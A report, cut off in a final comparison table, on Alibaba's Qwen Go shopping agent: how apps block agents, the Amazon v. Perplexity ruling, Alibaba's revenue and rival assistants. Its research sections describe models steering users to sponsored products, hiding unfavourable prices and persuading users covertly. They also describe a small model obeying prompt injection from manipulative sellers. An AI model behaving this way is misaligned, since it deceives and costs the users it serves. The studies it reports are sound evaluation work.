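Companies that join Alibaba's open platform have clearly agreed to let Qwen work with their services. Alibaba announced on 3 June that the Qwen app was admitting agents and "skills" from other companies, and the first logistics and home rental partners appeared two months later. *Qwen opens platform to third-party AI Agents* (Wu, 2026) lists the fast-food chain KFC, Luckin Coffee and the drinks chain Mixue among the newcomers. *Alibaba opens Qwen to KFC, Luckin Coffee, and airlines* (Li, 2026) reports that airlines were also joining. Yingmi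 Fund, one of the August partners, has an agent that suggests investments based on the user's portfolio, according to China Economic Review.

Qwen Go builds on the Qwen app's services, so it can probably use these partners, although no report shows it doing so. But the partners decide what their agents offer, and an airline has much less reason to build an agent that pays compensation than to sell tickets through Qwen.

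### How an app can keep an agent out

The simplest way is to offer no service interface, or to refuse access to it. That stops a direct connection but leaves the screen.

Login checks are the next obstacle. An app can compare the device and network with those the user normally uses, then require a code or a face scan, or block the login. A cloud phone is more likely to be challenged or blocked because it is a new device in a data centre. The user can supply a code, but can't do much about a block.

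After login, an app can look for signs that software is doing the tapping. Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance’s AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025) explains that an assistant that imitates human taps can trigger fraud controls. The app may then show a CAPTCHA, log the user out or suspend the account. These checks can also flag legitimate users, such as people who operate their phones with accessibility software.

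Contract terms still restrict agents when technical checks fail. Amazon's conditions of use forbid "data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools", according to Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping*. Customers have accepted these terms, so their accounts are at risk when an agent breaks them. A suspended WeChat account would be far worse than a failed errand for someone who uses the app to talk to family and colleagues.

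### The Doubao phone

ByteDance's phone assistant is the closest Chinese precedent. In December 2025, ByteDance and the manufacturer ZTE released the Nubia M153 phone with the Doubao assistant built in. They sold it in small numbers at RMB 3,499, and resale prices reached RMB 36,000, according to Yicai's *一手实测努比亚“豆包AI手机”，支付环节交还用户执行* (吕倩, 2026). When a user asked for the best price on a product, the assistant could move between shopping apps by reading the screen and simulating taps.

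It could do this because ZTE had given it an Android permission called INJECT_EVENTS, which lets software send taps to other apps. Only software signed with the phone maker's system key can have this permission. In effect, the assistant was part of the operating system and didn't need consent from the other apps' makers.

Within days, WeChat logged users out with a message about an abnormal login environment, and the Agricultural Bank of China's app also blocked ByteDance's assistant, according to Li, Lv and Zheng (2025), in *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent*. Alibaba's apps soon followed. Pandaily's *Doubao AI Phone Faces App Compatibility Issues Following Launch* (2025) listed Taobao, its fast-delivery service Taobao Flash, the second-hand marketplace Idle Fish and Damai among the apps reported to be blocking logins.

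ByteDance withdrew the WeChat feature. TMTPost reported in *AI Assistant “Doubao” to Tighten Rules on Automated Smartphone Operations* (2025) that on 5 December the company also announced limits on using Doubao in financial apps, in some games and to collect rewards automatically.

#### The 2026 phone

The successor, the Nubia NaviX Ultra, went on sale on 16 September 2026 from RMB 5,999. Two days earlier, ByteDance had introduced a protocol called SAEP that lets an app's owner declare whether the assistant may operate the app. The owner can refuse all actions or only certain ones, such as posting content, deleting things or claiming rewards.

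For the first 30 days, ByteDance's assistant could work in other companies' apps only if those companies had agreed. After that, ByteDance would no longer treat a company's silence as refusal, and would gradually give the assistant access to the remaining apps according to their risk.

每日经济新闻 tried the phone on the first day and could not get it to act inside WeChat, RedNote, Meituan or Taobao. Yicai's reporter asked for a hot latte. The assistant couldn't order through Taobao Flash or JD.com, so it suggested Douyin, ByteDance's own video app. It found a Luckin shop there and left the payment to the reporter, so the coffee order went through ByteDance's app.

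The assistant worked in outside apps in some cases. Yicai's reporter could order a car from Cao Cao, a ride-hailing company that had signed up. *包罗万象的AI智能体手机 努比亚NaviX Ultra*, a user review by 智能与家SmartHome (2026), describes the assistant starting navigation in Baidu Maps and sending a work message with one instruction.

When the notice period ended on 14 October, ByteDance published the list of 155 refusals. 澎湃新闻's *豆包手机助手：主动对银行、支付等金融类应用限制相关的操作能力* (2026) counted 66 apps from Tencent and its affiliates, including WeChat, and 23 from Alibaba and its affiliates. Alibaba's included Taobao, Alipay, Amap and the Qwen app itself. Meituan refused for 11 apps, and the list also included the shopping platform Pinduoduo, RedNote, several banks and all three big mobile operators. Nubia responded that the agent's abilities would keep evolving, according to 证券时报's *150余款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手*.

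A week later, ByteDance said on its website that the assistant was also limiting its own actions in banking, payment and lending apps. There doesn't seem to be a newer list, or a test showing how many of the remaining apps ByteDance has opened.

The refusals apply to Doubao and don't automatically cover Qwen Go. But Tencent and Meituan compete with Alibaba as well as with ByteDance, so they have similar reasons to keep Qwen Go out. Alibaba would also find it awkward to complain, because it keeps a competitor's agent out of Taobao while wanting other companies' apps to admit its own agents. Its Qwen Intelligence package for phone makers is meant for tasks that cross several apps, and Zhang names Honor's Magic9 series and Robot Phone as the first devices to include it.

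### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main court test of whether a user's permission is enough is a US case about the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, which can shop on Amazon from a customer's account.

Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in Amazon's store. Perplexity went ahead and declined to have the assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

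The district court sided with Amazon in March 2026 and ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) summarises the court's view that an agent may break the law by entering an account after the website has prohibited it, even with the user's permission. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, soon paused the order and cancelled it on 4 August.

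#### Why the appeals court disagreed

The hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without permission, so the court examined how Comet works to decide who was accessing Amazon's computers. The browser runs on the customer's own computer and contacts Amazon directly. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on what to click but never contact Amazon's servers.

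The judges concluded that the assistant was a tool and that the customer was the one accessing Amazon. They also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary customers criminally liable for using an AI browser.

This victory was narrow. The court wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026), and added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Such terms mattered in an earlier case. The data company hiQ won an appeals ruling against LinkedIn under the same hacking law, but later lost over its contract with the site and accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban (Ropes & Gray, *Tool or Intruder*, 2026).

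#### What has happened since

On 10 September, the appeals court rejected Amazon's attempt to overturn the ruling, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relied more on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The ruling depends heavily on how Comet connects to Amazon, so new technical evidence could change the outcome. There seems to have been no further decision by early December.

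Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, on the evening of 20 September. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon had first asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, but Meta declined. The August ruling made it harder to sue an agent's developer for hacking, but it didn't require Amazon to allow any agent in its store.

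#### Would the reasoning cover Qwen Go?

Apps on Qwen Go's cloud phone contact other companies from Alibaba's servers, while Comet does so from the user's own device. Ropes & Gray warn that a court may decide differently when an agent contacts another company's servers without going through the user's device. Qwen Go's local-computer option is probably closer to Comet's design.

A reasonable counterargument draws on the Cablevision case, which the law professor Eric Goldman cites in a comment on McCarthy's article. Customers in that case remotely operated a television recorder on a company's equipment, and the court held that they made the recordings because they pressed the button. A user who tells a rented cloud phone to open an app could similarly claim to have opened it, though an agent, unlike the recorder, chooses many of its own taps.

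American rulings don't bind Chinese courts anyway. The case is useful to Alibaba mainly as a worked-out set of arguments.

### The arguments for and against letting agents in

Security is the platforms' best argument, especially for banks. Industry analysts told 澎湃新闻 that an agent reading the screen might capture a verification code in a notification, and that a mistaken transfer is hard to reverse. It is also unclear whether the bank, the customer, the AI company or the phone maker would have to cover the loss. For apps that give out coupons and rewards, the risk is that one person could use an agent to collect them on a large scale.

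The argument is weaker when a platform admits its own agent. Qwen Go makes much the same taps in Taobao that Doubao would make. Alibaba can monitor its own agent more closely and take responsibility for its errors, but that difference is probably not the whole explanation. Yicai reported that the AI company StepFun has reached cooperation agreements with Alipay, Meituan and the ride-hailing company Didi for its own agent phone. Alipay and Meituan both refused Doubao, so they can't object to all outside agents, and the terms of the deal must matter too.

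Advertising income gives platforms another reason to refuse. Pradeep Reddy Varakantham, a computer scientist interviewed in SMU's *Why ByteDance’s AI Phone Hit a Wall*, expects agents to threaten that income by reducing the time people spend in apps. Someone who sends an agent to buy a kettle won't see sponsored kettles or a toaster they might have bought on impulse. Amazon frames a related complaint as one about service quality, saying that agents bypass its personalised pages and show customers products without regard to their shopping history.

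Perplexity replies that an agent has the same permissions as the user it works for, and that easier shopping brings shops more sales. According to Atkins (2026), in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*, Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to suppress rivals to its own AI tools and "bombard" people with advertisements. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus. The judges had some sympathy for Perplexity's side, writing that a ban would "impair consumer choice".

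Amazon compares an agent to a food-delivery app, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part, while Perplexity compares it to a browser that fills in the customer's address at checkout. The browser comparison seems better for a program that only follows its user's instructions. It fits Qwen Go less well, because Alibaba runs shops and travel services itself. If Qwen Go logged in to JD.com, a customer's order history with Alibaba's competitor would pass through Alibaba's servers. JD.com could object to that even if it accepted agents in general.

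Varakantham suggests that apps could charge for interfaces and that agents could share revenue with them. Permissions for individual actions, like those in SAEP, would also help. A shop might let any agent read orders and request refunds but block it from reviews and prize draws. Qwen Go could then still do most of the errands people want from it.

### Chinese law has not settled the question

No Chinese court seems to have ruled on whether an app must admit a user's AI agent, and no regulator seems to have ordered an app to admit one. The industry ministry's network licence for the NaviX Ultra only cleared the phone for sale. SAEP is ByteDance's own protocol, and other companies don't have to follow it.

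The closest Chinese precedent favours the platforms. In 2016, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for the social network Weibo against Maimai, a professional networking app that had taken Weibo users' data. The court held that a company collecting user data through an open interface needs consent from both the platform and its users. But Maimai wanted the data for its own service, and some of it concerned people who had never joined Maimai. A court might be more lenient towards an agent that fetches a user's orders at their request.

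Tencent and Alibaba could each cite Article 13 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, which was revised in 2025. The article prohibits companies from getting around technical protections to obtain a competitor's data, so Tencent could use it if Qwen Go evaded WeChat's checks. It also prohibits maliciously making a service incompatible with another company's lawful product, so Alibaba could use it if WeChat blocked Qwen Go. But Alibaba would have to prove malice, and Tencent could point out that Alibaba's own Taobao blocks Doubao.

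## How does Alibaba earn from Qwen Go, and does that conflict with the user's interests?

Alibaba sells Qwen Go memberships from about RMB 19 a month, but it could probably earn far more from the purchases people make through the assistant. Merchants pay Alibaba for advertising and for sales, which gives the company a reason to recommend products that suit it better than the user. No published evidence shows Qwen Go doing this. Experiments with other shopping assistants suggest that most users wouldn't notice if it did.

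### Membership prices

Alibaba introduced these prices for the app's office assistant in August, according to 智东西. The last column is the monthly price divided by the usage it adds to the free quota, which everyone gets.

| Tier | Per month | Per year | Quota compared with free use | Monthly price per extra quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced (高级) | RMB 19 | RMB 200 | 2 times | RMB 19.00 |
| Elite (精英) | RMB 49 | RMB 568 | 5 times | RMB 12.25 |
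| Flagship (旗舰) | RMB 128 | RMB 1,499 | 20 times | RMB 6.74 |

All three tiers had the same features and Alibaba's newest flagship model, so paying more bought only more use. 第一新声's *一年最高1499元，千问上线付费会员，豆包之后又一款国民AI向办公场景要钱* (2026) put the free quota at about 13 uses of the office assistant, renewed the next day. A reporter from Southern Metropolis Daily found that every function also worked without payment. Alibaba sold video-generation credits separately.

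The November offer for Qwen Go members took 50% off the first month, for a minimum of RMB 9.90, and 30% off the first year, for a minimum of RMB 139, according to ITBear科技资讯. These figures suggest list prices of about RMB 19.80 a month and RMB 199 a year, close to the August prices of RMB 19 and RMB 200.

The similar prices make it more likely that this is the August membership, extended to Qwen Go and repriced slightly. Alibaba does not seem to have confirmed that, or that the paid quotas are still 2, 5 and 20 times the free one. It also hasn't explained how much of the quota an errand uses. The free quota is generous if a 27-step errand counts as one use, but it may not cover even one errand if every step counts.

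### What the Qwen app costs Alibaba

The Qwen app had 167 million monthly users in June 2026, second in China to ByteDance's Doubao, according to figures from the research company QuestMobile, cited by the technology account 科技头版. Alibaba reported a higher number, more than 300 million monthly users of "Qwen's consumer interface", in an earnings release quoted by 24/7 Wall St. That figure probably includes people who use Qwen inside other Alibaba apps.

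To attract users, Alibaba spent RMB 3 billion during the Spring Festival in early 2026 on free milk tea and takeaway meals for people who ordered through the app. 第一新声 reported that the research firm DataEye estimated the whole campaign cost about RMB 6 billion, or RMB 144 for each daily user gained. Most users pay nothing, and a user on the cheapest membership would need more than seven months to cover that RMB 144.

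The running costs are larger still. Alibaba's AI Labs and Applications division had an adjusted loss of RMB 10.5 billion on revenue of RMB 4.4 billion in the quarter ending in September, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026). The loss was RMB 3.4 billion a year earlier and RMB 13.9 billion in the June quarter. Alibaba attributed the year-on-year increase to investment in AI and the cost of inference (the computing needed to run models) for the Qwen app.

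This loss is the whole division's, not Qwen Go's specifically. Alibaba formed the division by combining its model laboratories, the Qwen consumer business and QwenWork, a product for companies. The quarter ended two weeks before Qwen Go launched, so the cost of serving its users will first affect the December quarter's results. That cost could be substantial, because 第一新声 estimates that one agent run uses dozens of times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as an ordinary conversation, and sometimes over a hundred times as many.

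Subscriptions alone are unlikely to cover such costs. 科技头版 calculated that if 1% of the June users bought the cheapest membership, Alibaba would collect about RMB 32 million a month. That is RMB 95 million a quarter, or less than 1% of the division's loss. To cover the whole loss at RMB 19 a month, Alibaba would need 184 million subscribers, which is more than the total number of people who used the app in June.

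### Commission and advertising

Merchants already pay Alibaba advertising fees and commissions on Taobao and its sister site Tmall, where established brands run their shops. These payments brought in RMB 75.0 billion in the September quarter, 5% less than a year earlier, 凤凰网财经 reported. Alibaba said this income fell because it had begun deducting some merchant subsidies from it, and would otherwise have grown by 1%.

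Qwen Go can increase this income without a new fee. If it helps someone buy a monitor they would otherwise have put off buying, Taobao presumably earns its usual commission. According to 饶, Alibaba's management said in August that 250 million people had first tried AI-driven shopping through the Qwen app. 饶 cautioned that task completion and actual sales still needed checking.

Alibaba could also charge merchants extra for orders that come through the assistant. In August, 科技头版 found no confirmation that Qwen did so, and there seems to have been none since. ByteDance already charges merchants extra for some hotel bookings made through Doubao, at a combined rate of about 12%. At that rate, an RMB 500 hotel room would earn Alibaba RMB 60, three times the monthly price of the cheapest membership.

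Advertising is harder to predict. People who shop through an agent see fewer advertisements, but each place on a shortlist of three products would be very valuable. Alibaba could sell those places, or keep them free of advertising and hope that extra sales make up for the lost income.

硬AI reported a Morgan Stanley forecast that China's consumer AI market will be worth about RMB 300 billion in 2030 and perhaps RMB 1.6 trillion in 2040, mainly from advertising and commissions. That implies growth of about 18% a year between 2030 and 2040. The forecast covers the whole industry, and nobody can know how much of the market Alibaba would get.

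The 2030 figure also roughly equals what Alibaba now collects from Taobao and Tmall merchants in a year, at the September quarter's rate. Some of the forecast income would probably replace existing advertising and commission. If a shopper uses Qwen Go to buy a kettle they would otherwise have found by searching Taobao, an analyst might count the commission as AI revenue, but Alibaba would earn no more overall.

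### Income from cloud computing

Qwen Go creates demand for Alibaba's cloud business, because every errand needs a model and many need a virtual phone or computer. But when the Qwen app uses Alibaba's servers, any payment goes from one part of the company to another. That payment can make the cloud division's results look better, but it adds nothing to the group's income.

Alibaba does earn new money from outside customers by selling a separate subscription, Token Plan, for RMB 39 to RMB 312 a month. According to 北京商报's *千问AI平台上调Token Plan个人版订阅额度* (2026), subscribers can spend their credits in the Qwen app and in Alibaba's programming tools. The article doesn't mention Qwen Go, so the credits may not cover its errands.

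Alibaba could also use Qwen Go to win business customers. A bank or travel company that sees the assistant working on cloud phones might rent the same technology for its own agents. That is a reasonable motive for running a consumer service at a loss, but there is no public figure for how many business customers it has brought in.

### When is a small claim worth making?

People often give up on small refunds because the money doesn't seem worth the effort. 硬AI sees a business opportunity in these claims because an agent that does the searching and waiting makes some of them worth pursuing.

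Take a refund of RMB 52, the amount in the launch-day wok case, and suppose the chance of success is 60%. The expected value is

0.6 × RMB 52 = RMB 31.20

Someone who values their time at RMB 40 an hour loses RMB 8.80 on average by spending an hour chasing the refund. If Qwen Go chases it and the user spends five minutes supervising, that time costs RMB 3.33 and the user gains almost RMB 28 on average.

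The same assumptions give the smallest claim worth making, which is the cost of the time divided by the chance of success.

| | Cost of the user's time | Smallest worthwhile claim |
|---|---|---|
| One hour of work | RMB 40.00 | RMB 66.67 |
| Five minutes of supervision | RMB 3.33 | RMB 5.56 |

Claims between about RMB 6 and RMB 67 are therefore worthwhile for this person only with an assistant. The result depends much more on time than on the chance of success. With five minutes of supervision, a RMB 52 claim is worth making even if it succeeds only one time in 15. But if the user spends 50 minutes logging in twice, answering questions and correcting a mistake, the claim loses money again.

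The calculation leaves out a membership fee and Alibaba's computing costs. One successful RMB 52 refund a month would cover the fee at the cheapest tier. Free users don't see the computing costs, but those costs affect whether Alibaba will keep offering to chase small refunds.

Merchants may change their behaviour too. Suppose 1,000 people buy a wok and the shop then cuts the price by RMB 52. If 5% of them claim the difference, the shop pays RMB 2,600. If assistants raise the share to 60%, it pays RMB 31,200. To avoid this, the shop might shorten the price-protection period or delay the price cut until it ends. Early users would then gain more from Qwen Go than later ones.

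### One company on several sides

Alibaba and its affiliate Ant supply the assistant, the shop and the payment service, and merchants pay for much of this business.

Alibaba sometimes lets Qwen Go claim refunds from merchants who pay Alibaba. This can serve Alibaba's interests because the seller normally pays for price protection, while Alibaba benefits if shoppers trust Taobao enough to buy without waiting for a lower price. An RMB 52 refund is also cheap advertising for both the shop and the assistant, especially when the press reports it.

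Other errands put more strain on this arrangement:

- A price alert may lead the user to buy later, more cheaply or not at all, which reduces commission.
- A thorough search may find that another company's shop is cheaper, in which case Alibaba loses the sale.
- Members pay a fixed fee, so every extra order the assistant checks costs Alibaba money. It has a reason to stop after ten orders even when the eleventh qualifies for a refund.

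Alibaba also supplies AI to the merchants. 阿里巴巴's *2026年六月底止季度业绩公告* (2026) describes tools that automate their product listings, marketing and customer service. Qwen Go could therefore end up negotiating a refund with another Alibaba AI that works for the shop. Alibaba does not seem to have said publicly whether Qwen Go can see the shop's lowest acceptable offer, or whether the shop's AI can see the buyer's budget.

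#### How does Qwen Go choose products?

Alibaba has not disclosed how Qwen Go ranks products, whether merchants can pay for a place on its shortlist, or whether commission affects the order. In the November press test, the assistant picked three monitors from Taobao, but the tester didn't report how it chose them. Taobao also has its own Qwen shopping assistant, which Alibaba says has covered everything from finding ideas to after-sales service since May. It isn't clear whether the two assistants use the same ranking.

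In the published shopping demonstrations, Qwen Go has compared products only within Taobao. Even if the ranking is unbiased, the best deal it finds there may cost more than one on JD.com or Pinduoduo. Other shopping sites may block the assistant, so a narrow search doesn't prove that Alibaba is favouring itself.

Article 40 of China's E-Commerce Law requires platforms to clearly label paid placements in search results as advertising. A shortlist of three monitors serves much the same purpose as a page of search results, so there's a good case for applying the rule to it. But courts may still have to decide whether an assistant's recommendation counts as a search result. The rule also doesn't clearly cover favoring products that earn the platform more when no seller has paid for placement.

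### What shopping agents do in experiments

An assistant may favour some products even when nobody has told it to. Allouah, Besbes, Figueroa and colleagues built a mock online shop for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) and sent AI agents to buy from it. They randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings, reviews and labels to measure how each affected the agents' choices.

All the models favoured products in the top row, but they favoured different columns. They tended to avoid products marked as sponsored and to choose those endorsed by the platform. Lower prices and better ratings made a product more likely to be chosen, as they do with people, but the strength of these effects varied greatly between models.

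Taobao decides which products appear at the top and which receive its badges. If these influence Qwen Go as they did the models in the study, Alibaba could steer purchases, even by accident, by changing the shop's pages without changing the assistant. However, the study tested older models than those in Qwen Go, and Alibaba may have trained its assistant to search more carefully.

*Magentic Marketplace*, a study by Microsoft researchers (Bansal, Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2025), found another bias in a simulated market where AI agents shopped for customers and other agents represented competing businesses. A typical run had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The best models came close to the ideal result when the search gave them the right businesses to choose from. But all the models tended to accept the first proposal they received, so responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as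 much advantage as making a better offer.

The researchers also had some businesses try to manipulate the customers' agents. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt. Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, sent all its payments to the manipulative businesses when they used strong prompt injection, and ordinary sales tricks also swayed it. Qwen Go almost certainly uses a much stronger model, so this result is a reason to test Qwen Go but little evidence of how it would perform.

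#### When the company wants to steer

The most relevant experiments, in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested how models treat users when the company running the assistant profits from a particular choice. Most of the models put the company's interests ahead of the user's in at least some situations. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product 83% of the time, even though it cost almost twice as much, and GPT-5.1 interrupted a purchase 94% of the time to present a sponsored option. Qwen 3 Next, an earlier Alibaba model, hid prices in comparisons that looked bad for the sponsor in 24% of cases.

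These results show that a company can get such behaviour from a model by telling it about a sponsor, though not that Alibaba has given Qwen Go any such instructions. A model's good behaviour by default is less reassuring in light of them, because the company writes the instructions and users can't read them.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which a total of 2,012 people each chose an e-book to keep, using either an ordinary search engine or an AI assistant. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When the assistant tried to persuade people to take a sponsored book, 61.2% did, compared with 22.4% of those who saw the sponsored books placed prominently in search results.

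Most participants did not notice the steering. When the researchers told the assistant to hide its intent, fewer than 10% noticed. A "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the steering's effect. An advertising label on Qwen Go's shortlist might therefore satisfy the law but do little to protect buyers.

The participants' books were free, so a poor choice had almost no consequence. People may resist more when they spend their own money. Someone buying a RMB 4,500 refrigerator would probably check the price elsewhere, but for socks or phone cables they would more likely accept the first reasonable suggestion, much as the participants did.

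#### When agents bargain

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun, Nian and colleagues (2025) had AI buyers and sellers negotiate the prices of 100 real products, including cars and electronics. Some models consistently got better prices than others. The agents also made expensive mistakes, such as exceeding the buyer's budget or accepting an unreasonable deal.

Anthropic found a similar difference with real goods. In *Project Deal* (2026), 69 Anthropic employees had versions of Claude trade their belongings for them, and the agents completed 186 deals. In parallel runs, the company gave some people a stronger model and others a weaker one. The stronger model sold for more and bought for less, but people with the weaker model rated their deals about as fair as people with the stronger one did.

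A user whose assistant bargains with a merchant and gets RMB 70 has no easy way to know whether a better negotiator would have got RMB 200. Under Alibaba's August tiers, no paying member got a stronger model than another, which avoids charging more for better bargaining. But if merchants eventually use stronger models than their customers, buyers could lose money without realising it.

### Do trust and competition prevent steering?

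Alibaba has a good commercial reason to be honest. People who feel cheated by an assistant will stop giving it errands, and they may also stop shopping on Taobao. The company has spent billions of yuan attracting users to the Qwen app and would be foolish to drive them away for slightly more commission on a sale. Dissatisfied users can also switch to other companies' assistants.

This reasoning works best for large price differences on standard products. If Qwen Go recommended a monitor for RMB 1,800 that JD.com sold for RMB 1,400, many buyers would find out within a minute, and one of them would probably post about it online. The reasoning works less well when the assistant chooses among similar products, because few people could tell whether the second-best kettle was listed first because of its reviews or its commission.

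If a small bias makes someone who spends RMB 1,000 a month through the assistant pay 2% too much, they lose RMB 20 a month, slightly more than the cheapest membership costs. They would have to compare many purchases to notice such a small difference, and people use an assistant partly to avoid making those comparisons.

Competition is also weaker inside Taobao because Alibaba keeps out ByteDance's Doubao phone assistant. A customer who dislikes Qwen Go's recommendations can shop by hand or go to another platform, but can't use Doubao to shop on Taobao. The threat of losing users would restrain Alibaba more if rival agents could search Taobao and show customers better offers.

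In the example where 1% of users buy the cheapest membership, Alibaba earns RMB 95 million a quarter from them, while Taobao and Tmall merchants pay it almost 800 times as much. Membership fees are therefore too small for now to make users Alibaba's most important customers financially. Alibaba won't necessarily side with merchants, though, because they pay only because shoppers come.

Regulators could step in, but they may be slow. In April 2021, China's market regulator fined Alibaba RMB 18.2 billion for preventing merchants from selling on competing platforms, which it said Alibaba had done since 2015. Steering by an assistant would be harder to prove, because each user sees a different shortlist and the steering may not follow a written rule.

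An independent test could find out more quickly. A tester could choose 50 standard products, such as a particular monitor or a given size of washing powder, and ask Qwen Go for the lowest final price on each. A full search of Taobao would then show how much money buyers lose through poor ranking, and a search of two rival shops would show how much more they lose because Qwen Go's search is narrow. Repeating the test with requests for "a good" monitor or washing powder would reveal more, since a vague request gives the assistant more room to favour a merchant.

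Users can reduce that room by making a precise request. "Find the lowest final price for this model, including delivery" is easy to check against another shop. With a vaguer request, they can ask Qwen Go what it searched and why it left out cheaper options, but its explanation may not reveal a preference built into the ranking. A quick look at a shop Alibaba doesn't own is a better check for expensive purchases.

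## How does Qwen Go compare with Muse, Dots and Doubao's assistant?

Qwen Go's main rivals are Meta's Muse, OpenAI's Dots and Xiaodou (小豆), a new assistant from the team behind ByteDance's Doubao. Alibaba owns Taobao, so it can give Qwen Go access without another company's permission. Muse and Dots are built to use many outside services and can complete a purchase once the user approves it. Nobody seems to have published a test comparing Qwen Go with any of these rivals on the same tasks, so there is no basis for ranking their performance.

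### Was Qwen Go an answer to Muse?

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Instinct, a start-up that makes a similar assistant, raised $1 billion at a valuation of $10 billion, 每日经济新闻 reported. On 29 September, OpenAI announced Dots, and the financial news site 华尔街见闻 carried reports of two more personal agents, one from the agent company Manus and one that ByteDance was preparing under the name "Spell".

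Much of the Chinese press treated Qwen Go as part of this rush. The headline of the November test on 网易 calls it "Alibaba's version of Muse", and the article describes companies in China and abroad as following Muse's success. The timing is consistent with this, since Alibaba presented its plan for a personal assistant on 22 September, two weeks after Muse appeared, and announced Qwen Go three weeks later.

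But Alibaba is very unlikely to have built the technology in five weeks. The Qwen app was already running errands early in the year, and Alibaba had presented the predecessor of Qwen-UI-Agent, its model for operating screens, in December 2025. Even if Qwen Go doesn't use Qwen-UI-Agent, Alibaba was working on agents that operate apps long before Muse.

Muse may well have influenced when Alibaba launched Qwen Go and how it presented the product. A company might launch this way, with a waiting list and a few users' videos, if it wanted to announce a product before it could serve everyone. This is a guess, since many companies open new products gradually and no public account from inside Alibaba explains the timing.

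The other companies had also started early. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes Muse as long in development, and ByteDance had reportedly been testing Spell internally since April. Muse's popularity probably led several companies to rush out products they were already building.

### What the rivals do

#### Muse

Muse runs on its own virtual computer in Meta's cloud, and people message it in the Muse app or WhatsApp. In its launch statement, Meta (2026) says Muse can open a browser, fill in forms, negotiate and keep working after the user closes the app. Meta's examples include booking travel, selling a car for more money and lowering a bill. Muse is free for most uses, with paid plans for people who want more. At launch, it was available only to adults in the US (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*).

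Meta has given far more detail about Muse's security than Alibaba has about Qwen Go's. A second agent, the Sentinel, runs separately from Muse on the same virtual computer and must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. Users can see a full record of what Muse has done and plans to do. Muse can use stored passwords but can't read them, whereas one way to log in to Taobao with Qwen Go is to send the assistant a verification code in the chat. The details about Muse come from Meta, not from an outside audit.

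#### Dots

Each Dot is an assistant inside ChatGPT with its own cloud computer. OpenAI announced Dots on 29 September in *Introducing dots*. At that time, people with personal accounts needed the Pro plan, which starts at $100 a month. On 2 December, OpenAI added Dots to the $20 Plus plan worldwide and extended them to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland.

Cost was one reason for the delay. An OpenAI executive calls the feature "compute-heavy" in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI now sends many tasks to cheaper models. It says one of them, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks. The $20 plan still costs about seven times as much as Qwen Go's cheapest membership, although it also includes the rest of ChatGPT Plus.

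If the user agrees, a Dot can log in to websites with passwords saved in 1Password or in ChatGPT's own password manager. People can talk to their Dot in ChatGPT, on Slack or by phone, oaoage's *dots* (2026) reports, but OpenAI does not seem to have announced that a Dot can phone a restaurant for them.

#### Xiaodou

ByteDance opened an invitation-only public test of Xiaodou on 24 November. Xiaodou is separate from both the Doubao app and the Doubao phone assistant, which Taobao and many other apps blocked. With permission, it can connect to the video app Douyin, the work app Feishu, and the user's calendar and health data. 每日经济新闻 reported that ByteDance plans to move Xiaodou's abilities into the main Doubao app. The Doubao app had 419 million monthly users in September and the Qwen app had 158 million, according to QuestMobile figures cited by 凤凰网科技.

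An official video shows Xiaodou estimating when a user's cat food will run out, asking whether to buy more, and placing the order after the user agrees. 扬子晚报 reported that Xiaodou can also phone restaurants, hotels and shops, but not private or foreign numbers. Qwen Go's calling feature is broader because it can call couriers.

凤凰网科技 tested Xiaodou for a day. It gathered 24 Douyin videos into a Feishu table and summarised a set of research notes in a little over ten minutes, but both phone tasks failed. Xiaodou refused to call a swimming pool about lessons because such enquiries were outside its permitted categories. It did call a restaurant, which hung up soon after Xiaodou announced that the call was AI-generated and recorded.

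#### Other Chinese assistants

凤凰网科技 also lists Tencent's 微信小微 (WeChat Xiaowei) and Ant's 灵光 2.0 (Lingguang) as competitors but doesn't describe what they can do. Neither product has enough public detail for a useful comparison. WeChat Xiaowei could become the most serious rival because Tencent owns WeChat, where people in China already chat, pay and use small apps from thousands of businesses.

### The four assistants in early December 2026

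| | Qwen Go | Muse | Dots | Xiaodou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | Cloud phone, cloud computer or the user's own computer | Own cloud computer | Own cloud computer | Unknown |
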